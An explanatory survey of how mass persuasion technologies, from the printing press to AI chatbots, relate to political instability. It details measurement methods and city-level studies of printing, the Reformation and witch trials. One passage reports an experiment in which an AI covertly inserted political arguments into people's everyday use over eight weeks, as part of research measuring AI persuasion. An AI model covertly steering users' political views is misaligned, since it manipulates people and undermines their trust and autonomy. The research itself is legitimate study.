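# Mass persuasion technology and political instability, from early print to AI

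## What persuasion technology is and how its political effects are measured

A persuasion technology makes it cheaper to reach people with messages meant to change their views or actions, or makes those messages more effective. Examples include the printing press, radio, television, social media, and chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems that write text in reply to text. Religious or political upheaval followed some of these inventions, and scholars still disagree about how much of it the inventions caused. AI raises the question of whether politics will become less stable if persuasion becomes almost free.

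Political instability here means organised violence, revolt, persecution, or the breakdown of accepted rules for holding and transferring power. A change in opinion alone does not count, so an election swung by propaganda is not in itself instability if the losers leave office on schedule.

The modern worry about mass persuasion is about a century old. *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence by the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), contrasts two early views. Walter Lippmann saw citizens in 1922 as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, while Edward Bernays defended propaganda in 1928 by arguing that even distorted messages often inform. The survey defines persuasion neutrally, as any message, true or false, from a sender who may have an interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. The definition excludes bribes and coercion.

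### Falling costs, from books to conversations

Johannes Gutenberg built his press in Mainz around 1450. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimates that book prices then fell by around 85%, and credits cheaper paper and oil-based ink as well as the press. The best price data come from Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, who collected more than 1,600 book transactions from 1460 to 1625. In the 1460s, 200 printed pages cost close to 100 days of a labourer's wages; by 1600 they cost less than one. Prices for books of comparable format and content fell by 1.7 to 1.8% a year. Overall, prices fell by 2.4% a year, a rate at which an 85% fall takes about eighty years.

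Other series show a faster early drop. The historian van Zanden (2005), in *De timmerman, de boekdrukker en het ontstaan van de Europese kenniseconomie*, simulated the cost of producing a Dutch book from wages and paper prices, and found that it fell by 50 to 60% between 1475 and 1495. Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold report in an LSE Business Review article that competition also lowered prices, which fell by 25% in a city when one more printing firm set up there. The figures for the years before printing are much less reliable. AI Impacts notes in *Historic trends in book production* that a widely used English series relies on just 32 price quotes from before 1450, so the 85% is best read as a rough estimate.

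Print made copies cheap, but every buyer of a pamphlet got the same words, and a reader with an objection had to take it to a preacher or a neighbour. Answering people one at a time still took human labour, as it does when a campaign sends volunteers from door to door. An AI chatbot can respond to what each person has just said, in a very large number of conversations at once, with little human labour for each reply.

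Political campaigns save less by using chatbots once they pay to get voters to start talking to them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting voters' attention, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods, a saving of about a quarter to a half. They also judged ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up at the time, but expected that gap to narrow as more people used chatbots and the models improved.

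### The chain from message to instability

For cheap persuasion to destabilize politics, several things have to happen in turn:

cheaper messages → more exposure → changed views → changed action → instability

Exposure means whether, and how often, a message reaches a person. Each arrow is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Cheaper messages may just compete for the same few minutes of a person's attention. Chen and colleagues build their study on this point. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they separate *receiving* a message from *accepting* it, and they criticize most earlier work on AI persuasion for measuring only acceptance.

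It is just as uncertain whether a change in views leads to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, which is a large effect. But the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. Instructing the AI to rely on information was relatively more effective for changing attitudes but not for getting signatures, and people who learned more changed their attitudes more but were no more likely to sign. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI competed with a professional canvassing firm to solicit charitable gifts, and the share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

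A message may greatly shift people's survey answers without changing their behaviour. It may also get people to act without changing their minds, by prompting those who already agree to vote, sign petitions or march. Political scientists call this mobilization. An AI that proved poor at changing opinions could still be good at mobilizing supporters.

Signing a petition, giving to charity and voting are lawful acts within a working political order. Whether such acts together lead to revolt or persecution depends on many things besides the message, including how rulers and rivals respond. Researchers cannot assign uprisings at random, so the evidence on this last step has to come from history.

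### Measures of effect

The simplest measure is the percentage point, the plain difference between two percentages. A rise in support from 40% to 43% is 3 points.

Many experiments record answers on a scale, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and report the change in standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how far answers in a group typically lie from the average, so dividing the change by it makes results from different scales comparable. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one conversation in which an AI openly argued a case moved opinion by 0.36 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 64% of it. Chen and colleagues report a similar figure for their chatbots, but in different units: 0.363 points on a five-point scale. In the same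 experiment, the share of people supporting one policy rose by about 13 percentage points.

An intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a message, including those who never received it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an advertising experiment on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users in which only 64% of the people assigned to see a retailer's advertisements saw them. Purchases in the assigned group were 3% higher than in the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the difference were real, the effect on those who saw the advertisements would be about 4.7%. The intention-to-treat figure is the right one for a campaign deciding whether to spend the money, but it understates the message's effect on people who receive it.

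The persuasion rate corrects for this. It is the share of people reached by a message, among those not already convinced, who change their behaviour because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use it to put studies of voters, shoppers and donors on one footing:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, in percent.
- T is the treatment group, which has more access to the message, and C is the control group.
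- yT and yC are the shares of each group who take the action of interest, such as voting for a certain party.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group whom the message actually reaches.
- y0 is the share who would take the action if there were no message at all.

In any group, the people who act are those who would have acted anyway, plus those who would not otherwise have acted but received the message and were persuaded by it. With f as a fraction, this gives y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Writing this equation for each group and subtracting one from the other gives the formula.

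In an invented example, two towns each have 1,000 people, all of whom vote. A partisan television channel reaches 60% of the first town and 20% of the second, and the party it favours wins 42% in the first and 40% in the second. Nobody can observe y0, the party's share without the channel, because the channel reaches some people in both towns, but the same two equations give it as 0.40 − 0.20 × (0.02/0.40) = 0.39. The persuasion rate is then 100 × (0.02/0.40) × (1/0.61), or about 8.2%. In the first town, the channel reached 600 people, of whom 366 did not already favour the party. It changed the votes of 30 of those 366. In the second town it changed 10 votes, and the difference of 20 votes per 1,000 accounts for the 2-point gap between the towns' results.

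The same channel therefore has an effect of 2 points or of 8.2%, depending on the measure, and the two measures can differ far more. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a mailing that raises turnout by one point. If it reached only a tenth of the voters, and 80% were going to vote anyway, its persuasion rate is 50%. Persuasion rates can also bring results that look far apart closer together. They report that the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 points, while in another study free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* raised the Democratic share by 11.2 points. The persuasion rates are 11.6% and 20%.

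The best measure of persuasion depends on the question. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, argue that average effects are too conservative because they count people who needed no persuading. That is a fair objection when comparing messages. But an election or a riot depends on how many people are persuaded in total, and a very persuasive message that reaches only a few undecided people will persuade few.

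The persuasion rate also depends heavily on what researchers assume about exposure, which they often cannot observe. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, finds that messages assigning blame raised the share of people who donated by about 0.3 percentage points. The persuasion rate is 0.94% if the messages reached everyone they could have, but about 9.45% if they reached a tenth of that audience.

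Jun and Lee (2018) describe a deeper problem in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. The first fraction in the formula captures the effect on people whose exposure differed between the groups, while the second uses the unconvinced share of the whole population. If the two sets of people differ, the result may not be the persuasion rate for any group. Suppose a channel reaches one person in ten, all of them unconvinced, and persuades every one, while half the population was convinced from the start. The formula gives 200%. According to the abstract of the paper's published version, the usual measure often overstates the true rate. The measure also assumes that no message pushes people the other way, which is doubtful in heated politics. Persuasion rates are therefore useful for rough comparison, but a difference of a few points means little.

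### Study designs

In a **survey experiment**, researchers recruit people to fill in a questionnaire, pick some at random to see a message or hold a conversation, and compare their answers with those of the others. Because the selection is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message or conversation. The typical weakness is that participants are paid to focus on the message, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would get people's attention in ordinary life.

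A **field experiment** also uses random assignment, but people encounter the message where they ordinarily would. The *Washington Post* result came from one: researchers gave randomly chosen households in northeastern Virginia a subscription a month before the 2005 election for governor, then surveyed them about their vote. Field experiments are closer to real politics, but they usually cover one place and one campaign, and many people never open the newspaper. The two designs can produce very different results for the same technology. The single open AI argument had an effect of 0.36 SD, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found little effect when the AI inserted its arguments into people's everyday use over two months.

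A **natural experiment** uses an accident of geography, technology or timing in place of random assignment by a researcher. Cable companies added Fox News in some American towns before the 2000 election and not in others, and the study behind the 11.6% figure argues that, among otherwise similar towns, which ones got it was largely a matter of chance. The weakness of this method is that the differences in access may not be accidental, since a channel might go first to the towns where it expects a friendly audience.

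One way round that difficulty is to use an **instrumental variable**, which affects the outcome only through the cause under study. Rubin uses one in his work linking the printing press to the spread of Protestantism. Cities with more readers or more independence from princes might have taken up both printing and the new faith even if neither influenced the other, so a plain correlation between presses and Protestants proves little. Rubin therefore uses each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outward from there in rough circles, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press by 1500, and Rubin argues that distance from Mainz had no direct effect on religion. The method then compares cities using only the part of the difference in printing that distance predicts. No test can fully rule out that distance also affected religion in some other way, such as through trade or travelling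 preachers. The estimate also applies only to cities where distance affected whether they had a press, which excludes a great university town that would have had one wherever it stood.

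## Printing presses and the spread of Protestantism: the city-level studies

The Protestant Reformation began in 1517, less than seventy years after Gutenberg built his press. People have linked the two ever since. Martin Luther, a little-known professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, wrote ninety-five theses attacking abuses in the Catholic Church, including the sale of indulgences, and printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published them. Between 1517 and 1520 he wrote 30 works that sold more than 300,000 copies. Luther called the press "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace". Over the following decades, many city councils and princes in northern and central Europe broke with the pope, ended the privileges of the clergy and seized Church property.

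Reformers had made similar complaints long before. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016), in *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, point to the Waldensians of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Lollards, and the Bohemian followers of Jan Hus, whom the Church burned at the stake in 1415. Some demand for reform therefore existed for at least two centuries before Luther, so new demand alone is unlikely to explain why he succeeded where Hus failed. The press is an obvious candidate, but Europe changed in many other ways between 1415 and 1517, and with only one Reformation to study, we cannot tell from timing alone which change mattered. Economists have therefore compared cities, which differed both in whether they had presses and in whether they became Protestant.

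### Rubin's comparison of 756 cities

Rubin assembled data on 756 cities in central and western Europe. They include the 178 cities that had a press by 1500 and every other city with a population figure from 1500 or earlier in a standard dataset. The outcome is whether a city was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. The Protestant share rose from 11% to 29% and then to 34%.

Among cities with at least 10,000 inhabitants, 24.8% of those with an early press were Protestant by 1600, compared with 16.5% of those without one. Among smaller cities, the shares were almost equal, at 37.0% and 38.6%. When cities of all sizes are combined, 29.8% of those with a press were Protestant, compared with 35.1% of those without. That difference is small enough to be chance, and it also hides the influence of city size. Large cities turned Protestant less often, and they made up 59% of the cities with a press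 but only 16% of the others, because printers went where the customers were.

Rubin therefore adjusted for population and other features that could have attracted printers, reformers or both. These include whether a city had a bishop or university, whether it governed itself or answered to a lay lord or churchman, whether it lay on water, whether it belonged to the Hanseatic League of trading cities, and how close it was to other markets. He counted only universities that existed in 1450, because a press might have drawn scholars to a city. He also adjusted for region and for distance to Wittenberg and to Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate Protestant movement.

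The regional adjustment removes more than half of the cities. Every city in Italy and Spain stayed Catholic and every city in England and Scandinavia became Protestant, so comparing cities within those countries can't show whether printing made a difference. Most of the remaining cities were in the Holy Roman Empire, the patchwork of principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities that covered Germany and much of the surrounding area.

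After these adjustments, having a press made no difference in 1530 and a modest difference later. The theory predicts the reverse, since printed propaganda should have mattered most when the ideas were new. Rubin suspected that the adjustments had missed something, most likely literacy before printing, for which no good data exist. Literate places attracted printers, but many of the people who could read were churchmen with reason to resist reform. If presses were more likely to go to cities that were hard to convert, a simple comparison would understate the effect of printing.

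His remedy was the instrument of distance from Mainz. It predicts where presses went because, for some decades, only a small circle of Gutenberg's former apprentices and partners knew how to cast durable metal type. By Rubin's estimates, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 13 percentage points, other things being equal. The 2012 working paper gives these results:

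| | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | 200 | 361 | 316 |
| Effect of a press after adjustment, in points | 0.1 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Effect estimated from distance to Mainz, in points | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |
| Approximate 95% range of that estimate | 33 to 71 | 19 to 68 | 1 to 56 |

On these figures, a city with a press by 1500 was 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530 than a similar city without one. Rubin interprets the later decline in this gap as a sign that presses helped the Reformation to start, while other factors determined where it lasted. By 1600 many more cities had presses, rulers had taken sides, and the Catholic Church had organised its response.

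That reading is plausible, but the decline is less certain than it looks. The ranges overlap widely, and the 1530 estimate comes from a smaller set of cities because several regions had no Protestant cities yet, though Rubin reports broadly similar results when he uses that set for every date. By 1600, the difference between the instrumented estimate of 28.7 and the ordinary one of 11.0 is no longer statistically significant in his test.

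The figures also changed between versions. In a 2011 draft, Rubin put the effect at 57.4 points for cities in the Empire within ten miles of a press. In the abstract of the 2014 article, Rubin dropped the larger numbers and reported that press cities were "at minimum 29 percentage points" more likely to be Protestant by 1600. This matches the smallest of the three working-paper estimates, but the working paper's range for 1600 goes down almost to zero, so 29 points is not a statistical lower bound.

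### What else varies with distance from Mainz

Almost all of the estimated effect for 1530 depends on using distance from Mainz as an instrument for printing, since the estimate without it is 0.1. The case for a large early effect therefore requires that distance from Mainz influenced religion only through printing.

Rubin checked whether a city's distance from Mainz predicted other features that might affect its religion. It did not predict whether a city governed itself, had a bishop, lay on water or belonged to the Hanseatic League. It also did not predict distance from Wittenberg once he controlled for region and the other features. These results are reassuring, though a weak relationship could go undetected with only a few hundred cities.

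City growth is a harder problem for the instrument, distance from Mainz, because growing cities may have been more open to both new technology and new religion. Rubin found no link between distance from Mainz and growth in either the fifteenth or the sixteenth century, but he had usable population figures for only 135 cities in the first period and 192 in the second. Dittmar's earlier work on printing and city growth had found such a link for the sixteenth century. If printing caused that growth, the link doesn't undermine the instrument, because growth would be one of the ways presses helped spread Protestantism. But if cities near Mainz would have grown anyway, estimates based on the instrument wrongly attribute the effects of that growth to printing.

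Mainz was also the seat of an archbishop who helped elect the emperor, and both Mainz and Cologne, 90 miles away, stayed Catholic. The true effect of the press would be larger than Rubin's estimate if Church power was stronger near Mainz in ways that the bishop variable misses, and smaller if reformers had some advantage there.

Rubin's results also depend on the statistical model. When he used one designed for two yes-or-no variables, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 turned negative, though not clearly different from zero. The instrument also predicts presses less well when he looks only at German-speaking cities or only at the Empire, where the religious contest took place. Becker and colleagues, including Rubin, suggest that economists in this field should pay more attention to historical context when they choose and defend their instruments.

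Even a perfect instrument would not show how presses helped spread Protestantism. A city with a press in 1500 had print for years before anyone there had heard of Luther. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print culture raised the standing of the urban middle classes, who then had reason to challenge an order dominated by the Church and landowners. Researchers cannot separate this change from the effect of Protestant pamphlets with Rubin's data. They would also need to know what the presses printed.

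### What the presses printed, and the effect of competition

Dittmar and Seabold (2017), in *New Media and Market Structure*, measured the content of religious printing in German-speaking cities. They used a catalogue of some 299,000 editions published in Europe between 1454 and 1600. About 35% of these were religious, but the catalogue does not record which side a work took in the Reformation, and the beliefs of many writers had not been recorded.

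The researchers began with 459 authors whose religion they could establish from reference works, 234 Protestants and 225 Catholics. A statistical model then estimated which words and phrases each side used more often in its titles. Sixteenth-century titles suit this method because they are long, typically more than 140 characters. In German, phrases such as "sermon on the" suggested a Protestant author and "sacrament of the altar" a Catholic one. The model labelled 86% of the known authors correctly and did about as well on authors held out of its training. The researchers then used it to classify every other religious author as Protestant or Catholic. The error rate is tolerable for this purpose because random errors would tend to understate the difference between Protestant and Catholic printing.

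Their main argument is that competition between printers encouraged Protestant printing. Printers worked for profit, and most, in the words of the historian Andrew Pettegree, would "cheerfully print for both sides". But city councils at first opposed the reformers, and the councils usually gave their official printing to a single firm. That firm had reason to avoid Luther, while its rivals had less to lose and needed something new to sell. In Basel, where printers had concentrated on Latin works for scholars, Adam Petri took over the local market in Protestant writing. In Strasbourg all five major firms printed Protestant works, including the one that belonged to Johann Grüninger, a committed Catholic. High transport costs made local competition matter more. Books were heavy and easily damaged by water, so a popular work usually spread when a printer in another town reprinted it.

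Dittmar and Seabold compared 191 cities. Only 55 of the cities they studied had printing before 1517, and the median one had two firms, according to *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a Naked Capitalism article on an early version of the work. Among neighbouring cities, those with two or more firms in the decade before the Reformation produced about 265 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554 than those with just one. The standard error, a measure of likely chance variation, is 75. Having one firm rather than none made no detectable difference to this total.

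Having a press still affected whether a city printed much Protestant work. Having one firm raised the chance of producing at least 10 Protestant publications by 24 percentage points, and having competitors added another 26. For at least 50 publications, the increases were 16 and 34 points. Rubin's distinction between cities with and without a press therefore misses much of the variation, since it treats a town with one cautious printer the same as Strasbourg.

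Competition among printers might itself have been a sign of an open-minded city, so Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths to isolate its effect. Firms in the same city often colluded to fix prices or keep out newcomers, and these arrangements depended on individuals. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice, Nicholas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, formed a syndicate. Both died within a year, and the syndicate dissolved. A death also left the firm to heirs who often lacked the founder's skills and contacts, and newcomers moved in. Whether a printer died in 1512 or 1522 had little to do with a city's religious leanings, so deaths shortly before the Reformation created nearly random variation in competition. The researchers counted only printers still in business at or just before their death, because the death of a retired printer should have made no difference.

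Each printer's death between 1508 and 1517 was associated with about one more firm in the city. This may be partly because the count covers all firms active in those ten years, so it can include both a dead printer and his replacement. Each additional firm led to an estimated 134 more Protestant publications, with a standard error of 60. Without using printer deaths as an instrument, the estimate is 35.

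The evidence that competition favoured Protestants is weaker. In the simple comparison of totals, competing firms did not print noticeably more Catholic works. But they were about 31 percentage points more likely to reach 50 Catholic publications, nearly the same as for Protestant ones. When Dittmar and Seabold use printers' deaths to estimate the effect, an extra firm adds 56 Catholic publications. They acknowledge they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect on Protestant and Catholic printing. The safest reading is that competition increased religious printing in general, and that Protestants gained more because they had more new material and the established Church had more to lose from open argument.

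### From pamphlets to laws

Dittmar and Seabold's second outcome is whether a city passed a Reformation law between 1521 and 1554. These laws changed church services, set up public schools and expanded other public provision. They are a more exact measure than Rubin's labels because each law has a date and a text. The period ends just before the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which in most places gave rulers the right to decide their subjects' religion.

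The order of events fits a causal role for print. Before 1517, cities that later passed such laws produced similar religious works to cities that did not. Protestant printing rose in both groups from 1518, and a gap opened between them in the 1520s. In the cities that passed laws, the Protestant share of religious printing rose in the years before the law and was stable afterwards.

Across the 191 cities, a near-tripling of Protestant output between 1518 and 1521 was associated with a 6 to 9 percentage point higher chance that a city passed a law. This result was sometimes too imprecise to distinguish from zero, depending on how narrowly the researchers drew the geographical comparison. Using printers' deaths, they estimated that the same increase in output raised the chance by 22 to 34 percentage points.

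These larger figures are uncertain because the instrument may be weak. Economists usually look for an F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, above about 10. Here it is 17 in the simplest version, but it falls to 4.5 with the full set of adjustments and to 2.6 when only cities in the same neighbourhood are compared. In that last comparison, the estimated effect also drops to 17 points and is no longer statistically significant. The evidence that competition led to more Protestant printing is therefore stronger than the evidence that this printing led to new laws.

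In *Media, markets and institutional change*, an earlier version of the research, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) also report that competition made more difference in cities with the least legal independence from feudal lords. So print seems to have done more than help cities that were already free to choose reform.

### Clocks and presses

Another possibility is that printing was a marker of technical skill, and that skilled, prosperous towns were more open to reform. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) examines this by adding public mechanical clocks to Rubin's data. Clockmakers and early printers both needed skill in fine metalwork. About 60% of clockmakers were smiths of some kind, and Gutenberg was a goldsmith.

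The study covers 764 cities, of which 30% had a clock by 1450 and 22% had a press by 1500. Prosperous towns might have bought both, so the researchers kept distance from Mainz as the instrumental variable for presses and added one for clocks. This was solar eclipses, which some places had experienced at least twice within a century between 800 and 1283. The researchers argue that the eclipses aroused interest in astronomy and in astronomical instruments, from which the mechanical clock developed.

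The study found that having a clock made a town 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Having a press made a town 33 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530 and 36 points more likely by 1600. Clocks had no reliable effect on religion except through presses, which counts against the idea that technical skill in general, rather than printing, made towns Protestant.

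The study uses Rubin's data and the same instrument for presses, so it does not independently confirm his findings. With somewhat different adjustments, the estimate for 1530 falls from 52 to 33 points, and the effect no longer shrinks by 1600. The influence of print may therefore not have declined over the century, in which case there is no decline to explain.

The estimates also changed a great deal between drafts. In an earlier version of *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019) reported that a clock raised the chance of a press by only about 16 percentage points. They also treated the two main branches of Protestantism separately, and estimated that a press made a town 67 percentage points more likely to adopt Calvinism by 1600. They dropped the split after realising that almost all of the evidence on Calvinism came from Switzerland and five German towns.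 In all the studies, presses helped Protestantism, but the size of the estimated effect depends on choices about which reasonable researchers differ.

### Students, neighbours, princes and the Ottomans

Print was one of several ways the Reformation spread. The sociologists Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff argued in 2012 that university students carried it home. Towns that had sent many students to Wittenberg were more likely to adopt reform, while those with ties to strongly Catholic universities such as Cologne and Louvain were less likely to. Students spread reform through people they knew, but this could also have involved print, since a returning student was a likely person to read a new pamphlet and explain it to others. Rubin adjusted for whether a city had its own university, which doesn't measure where its young men went to study.

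In *Adopting a New Religion* (2012), the economist Davide Cantoni found that territories closer to Wittenberg were more likely to become Protestant, and explained this by rulers watching what their neighbours did. A prince who introduced the Reformation risked punishment by the emperor, but the risk was smaller if a powerful neighbour had already introduced it.

Rubin's own figures support the view that rulers, rather than readers, decided whether a city became Protestant. In the estimates that use distance from Mainz, doubling a city's distance from Wittenberg lowered its chance of being Protestant by about 9 percentage points in 1530 and 24 points in 1600. If readers had been deciding, the effect of distance should have shrunk over time, because pamphlets could cross the Empire quickly by reprinting.

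Rulers also stood to gain from reform, which let them take over Church property and escape the authority of bishops. In Rubin's estimates, cities under a lay lord were 19 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than cities under a churchman, and self-governing cities were 29 points more likely. Neither difference was clear in 1530. The form of government thus came to matter about as much as the press.

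The economist Murat Iyigun argued in *Luther and Suleyman* (2008) that Ottoman advances in eastern and central Europe distracted the Catholic powers from suppressing Protestants. The emperor Charles V and the pope made concessions to the reformers while the threat lasted. This helps explain why Luther's movement survived when earlier ones had not, and the main argument for the importance of print is that it explains the same thing. But the Ottoman threat affected the Empire as a whole, so it does little to explain why one German city became Protestant and another did not. Rubin therefore considers the two explanations complementary.

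### Preaching in a largely illiterate society

Many historians have doubted that print caused the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin wrote a classic account of printing's importance, *The Coming of the Book* (1958), but dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that the press gave birth to the Reformation. Robert Scribner emphasised oral culture, denied that the Reformation had mass support at the start, and wanted researchers to study its leaders and militants.

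The objection is that most people in sixteenth-century Germany could not read, and that the Reformation could take hold in a city without ordinary people reading Luther. In a typical city, a small group of educated priests and scholars introduced the Reformation, and many of them held Church positions that let them preach to the public. Councils then decided whether to protect them. In some northern trading cities, wealthy citizens with little political power supported reform to confront the established authorities.

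Defenders of print reply that people could learn a pamphlet's contents without reading it. A typical pamphlet was about eight pages long, cheap and easy to hide. Authors wrote them to be read aloud in public, and pedlars called out the titles to attract buyers. Broadsheets (single printed sheets) carried crude pictures mocking the pope, and a bystander who could read would often explain the text.

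Pamphlets also gave preachers material for their sermons. A sympathetic priest far from Wittenberg could follow Luther's latest arguments within weeks and repeat them on Sunday to people who would never buy a book. Dittmar and Seabold cite historians who found that in many German cities print first reached clergy and educated laymen, who then spread the ideas by word of mouth. In Augsburg, Protestant preaching began in 1520, after a wave of pamphlets. In several northern cities, reading groups met in the 1520s and laws changed in the 1530s.

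In Zürich, print and preaching were closely linked. A printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast in Zwingli's presence, and the city authorities arrested them. Zwingli defended them in a sermon, which then appeared as a pamphlet and started a public debate.

This reply convincingly explains how print could have mattered, but it limits the role of print. If pamphlets worked mainly through preachers, the press made a few hundred or a few thousand skilled persuaders more effective, and they did most of the persuading in person. The statistical evidence on pamphlets themselves is also thin. Rubin found that 43% of the German-speaking cities that produced religious pamphlets were Protestant in 1530, against 30% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Augsburg printed far more of these pamphlets than any other city, 123 titles by 1530, and was still officially Catholic that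 year. None of the city studies measures how much Protestant preaching each city heard, so they cannot separate the effect of pamphlets from that of preaching.

### From cities to individuals

The outcome in these estimates is a government's decision to adopt Protestantism, which may have followed public opinion, led it or ignored it. An effect of 29 or 52 percentage points on a city's chance of becoming Protestant therefore does not show what share of its people the press converted. Bohemia, for instance, remained nominally Catholic although Protestant ideas were popular there. Elsewhere, some subjects became officially Protestant because their prince converted, without changing their own beliefs.

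Small changes in opinion can produce large changes in the number of cities that adopt the Reformation. Suppose that ten cities each have 48% of their citizens in favour of reform, and that each council does what the majority wants. Pamphlets that win over 3 citizens in every 100 turn all ten cities Protestant, which raises the share of Protestant cities by 100 percentage points. In ten other cities where support is 30%, the same pamphlets win over just as many people but change no council's decision. The effect on cities depends on how many of them were already close to a majority, which nobody can observe for the 1520s.

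A press could also have changed a council's decision without persuading anyone. Pamphlets may have mobilized existing sympathisers by showing them that they were numerous enough to act. They may also have given a council respectable arguments for taking property it already wanted. No records show who read or heard which pamphlet and what they believed beforehand, so it is impossible to calculate a persuasion rate for Luther's writings.

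Comparisons between cities also miss any effect that print had on all of them. Preachers and pamphlets travelled from cities with presses to cities without them. If they helped convert those cities, the gap between the two groups understates the effect of the press. On the other hand, presses may have mainly affected which cities converted first, in a movement that would have spread anyway. Rubin acknowledges that we cannot observe how the Reformation would have gone if Luther had relied on scribes.

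## Print, persecution and religious war: the evidence on violence

No study appears to estimate the effect of printing presses on warfare. Studies of presses and conversion do not settle whether print also made Europe more violent, because a city could become Protestant without bloodshed, by passing a law that changed its church services. Rubin estimated that an early press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, but nobody can translate that figure into a chance of war. Religious war requires two sides, so a region may have become more dangerous if presses converted half of it than if they converted all of it.

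The closest study with war as its outcome is *Foreshadowing Mars* (Barber, Jetter and Krieger, 2023). It measures religious feeling in European states between about 1500 and 1714 by the frequency of religious words in books, and separately by the share of newborns given Christian names. Both measures rose in years when a solar eclipse was visible from the state's capital. Most Europeans took eclipses for supernatural signs. In the year after an eclipse, the state was also more likely to start a war, especially against an Islamic state. Using eclipses as an instrumental variable, the paper concludes that stronger religious feeling led to attacks. This assumes that eclipses affected war only through religious feeling, which would be wrong if, for example, kings took their astrologers' advice on when to attack.

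Barber and colleagues use books only to measure religious feeling. Eclipses changed the words in books, but the study found no link between eclipses and the number of books. The result supports one step in the argument from print to war, that religious feeling led to fighting, but it doesn't show that presses increased religious feeling.

### Witch trials in 553 cities

The closest quantitative test of the link between print and violence concerns witch trials. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. Belief in witches was much older, but medieval authorities had mostly tolerated people with a reputation for magic. In the fifteenth century, theologians and inquisitors developed a new theory that witches made pacts with the devil and conspired against Christian society.

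Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, combined this theory with practical instructions in *Malleus maleficarum*, first printed in Speyer in 1487. He had already helped convict and execute two women in Ravensburg in 1484, but church authorities had obstructed some of his other campaigns. In the book, Kramer therefore urged secular judges to try witches themselves, and to follow looser rules on torture, hearsay and detention than courts ordinarily did.

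A team of social scientists tested whether cities took up witch trials after printers issued the *Malleus*. Their data cover 553 cities with at least 2,000 inhabitants in and around the Holy Roman Empire, from 1400 to 1679. About a quarter held at least one trial. A catalogue of early printing lists 28 editions of the *Malleus*, from nine cities. The catalogue and the main analysis both end in 1650.

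For each city and year, the researchers recorded whether the city held its first witch trial, and they dropped the city from the data after that. The results therefore concern the adoption of witch-hunting, and reveal nothing about how many people a city killed. The researchers measured exposure to the book in two ways. One was the number of editions that printers had issued anywhere in the previous ten years. The other gave more weight to editions from nearby:

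exposure of city i = sum over printing cities j of (editions in j in the past ten years ÷ √distance from i to j)

They measured exposure to other cities' trials in the same two ways, using the number of people tried. They also adjusted for each city's position in the trade network, its form of government, unusual weather, and battles between Catholics and Protestants. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a first trial (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The model also allows for differences between cities in their underlying tendency to hold trials.

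| Factor | Odds of a first trial |
|---|---|
| 2.8 editions in the past ten years rather than 1.1 | 30% higher |
| One SD more direct trade links | 27% higher |
| One SD more links to well-connected cities | About 12 times as high |
| Free or imperial city | Roughly five times as high |
| Member of the Hanseatic League | 82% lower |
| Unusual temperature or rainfall | No clear difference |

A 30% rise in the odds is small in absolute terms because first trials were rare. If a quarter of the cities began trials over some 250 years, a city's average chance of starting them in a given year was about 1 in 1,000, and the increase brings that to about 1.3 in 1,000.

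The example of neighbours mattered more. A city was unlikely to begin trials unless there were some nearby, even when courts elsewhere were trying many people. The researchers argue that witch-hunting was costly and risky, so a magistrate who had read about the new theory might still hesitate until he saw a neighbouring city do it. The very large figure for links to well-connected cities fits this account, but it should be treated with caution because those cities were also larger and the main model does not adjust for population. A large city had more people to accuse and probably kept better records.

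The effect took time to appear. The researchers repeated the analysis with windows of 5 and 20 years instead of 10 and concluded that people needed time to read the book and pass on its ideas. Adding nine other witch-hunting manuals to the count did not change the results.

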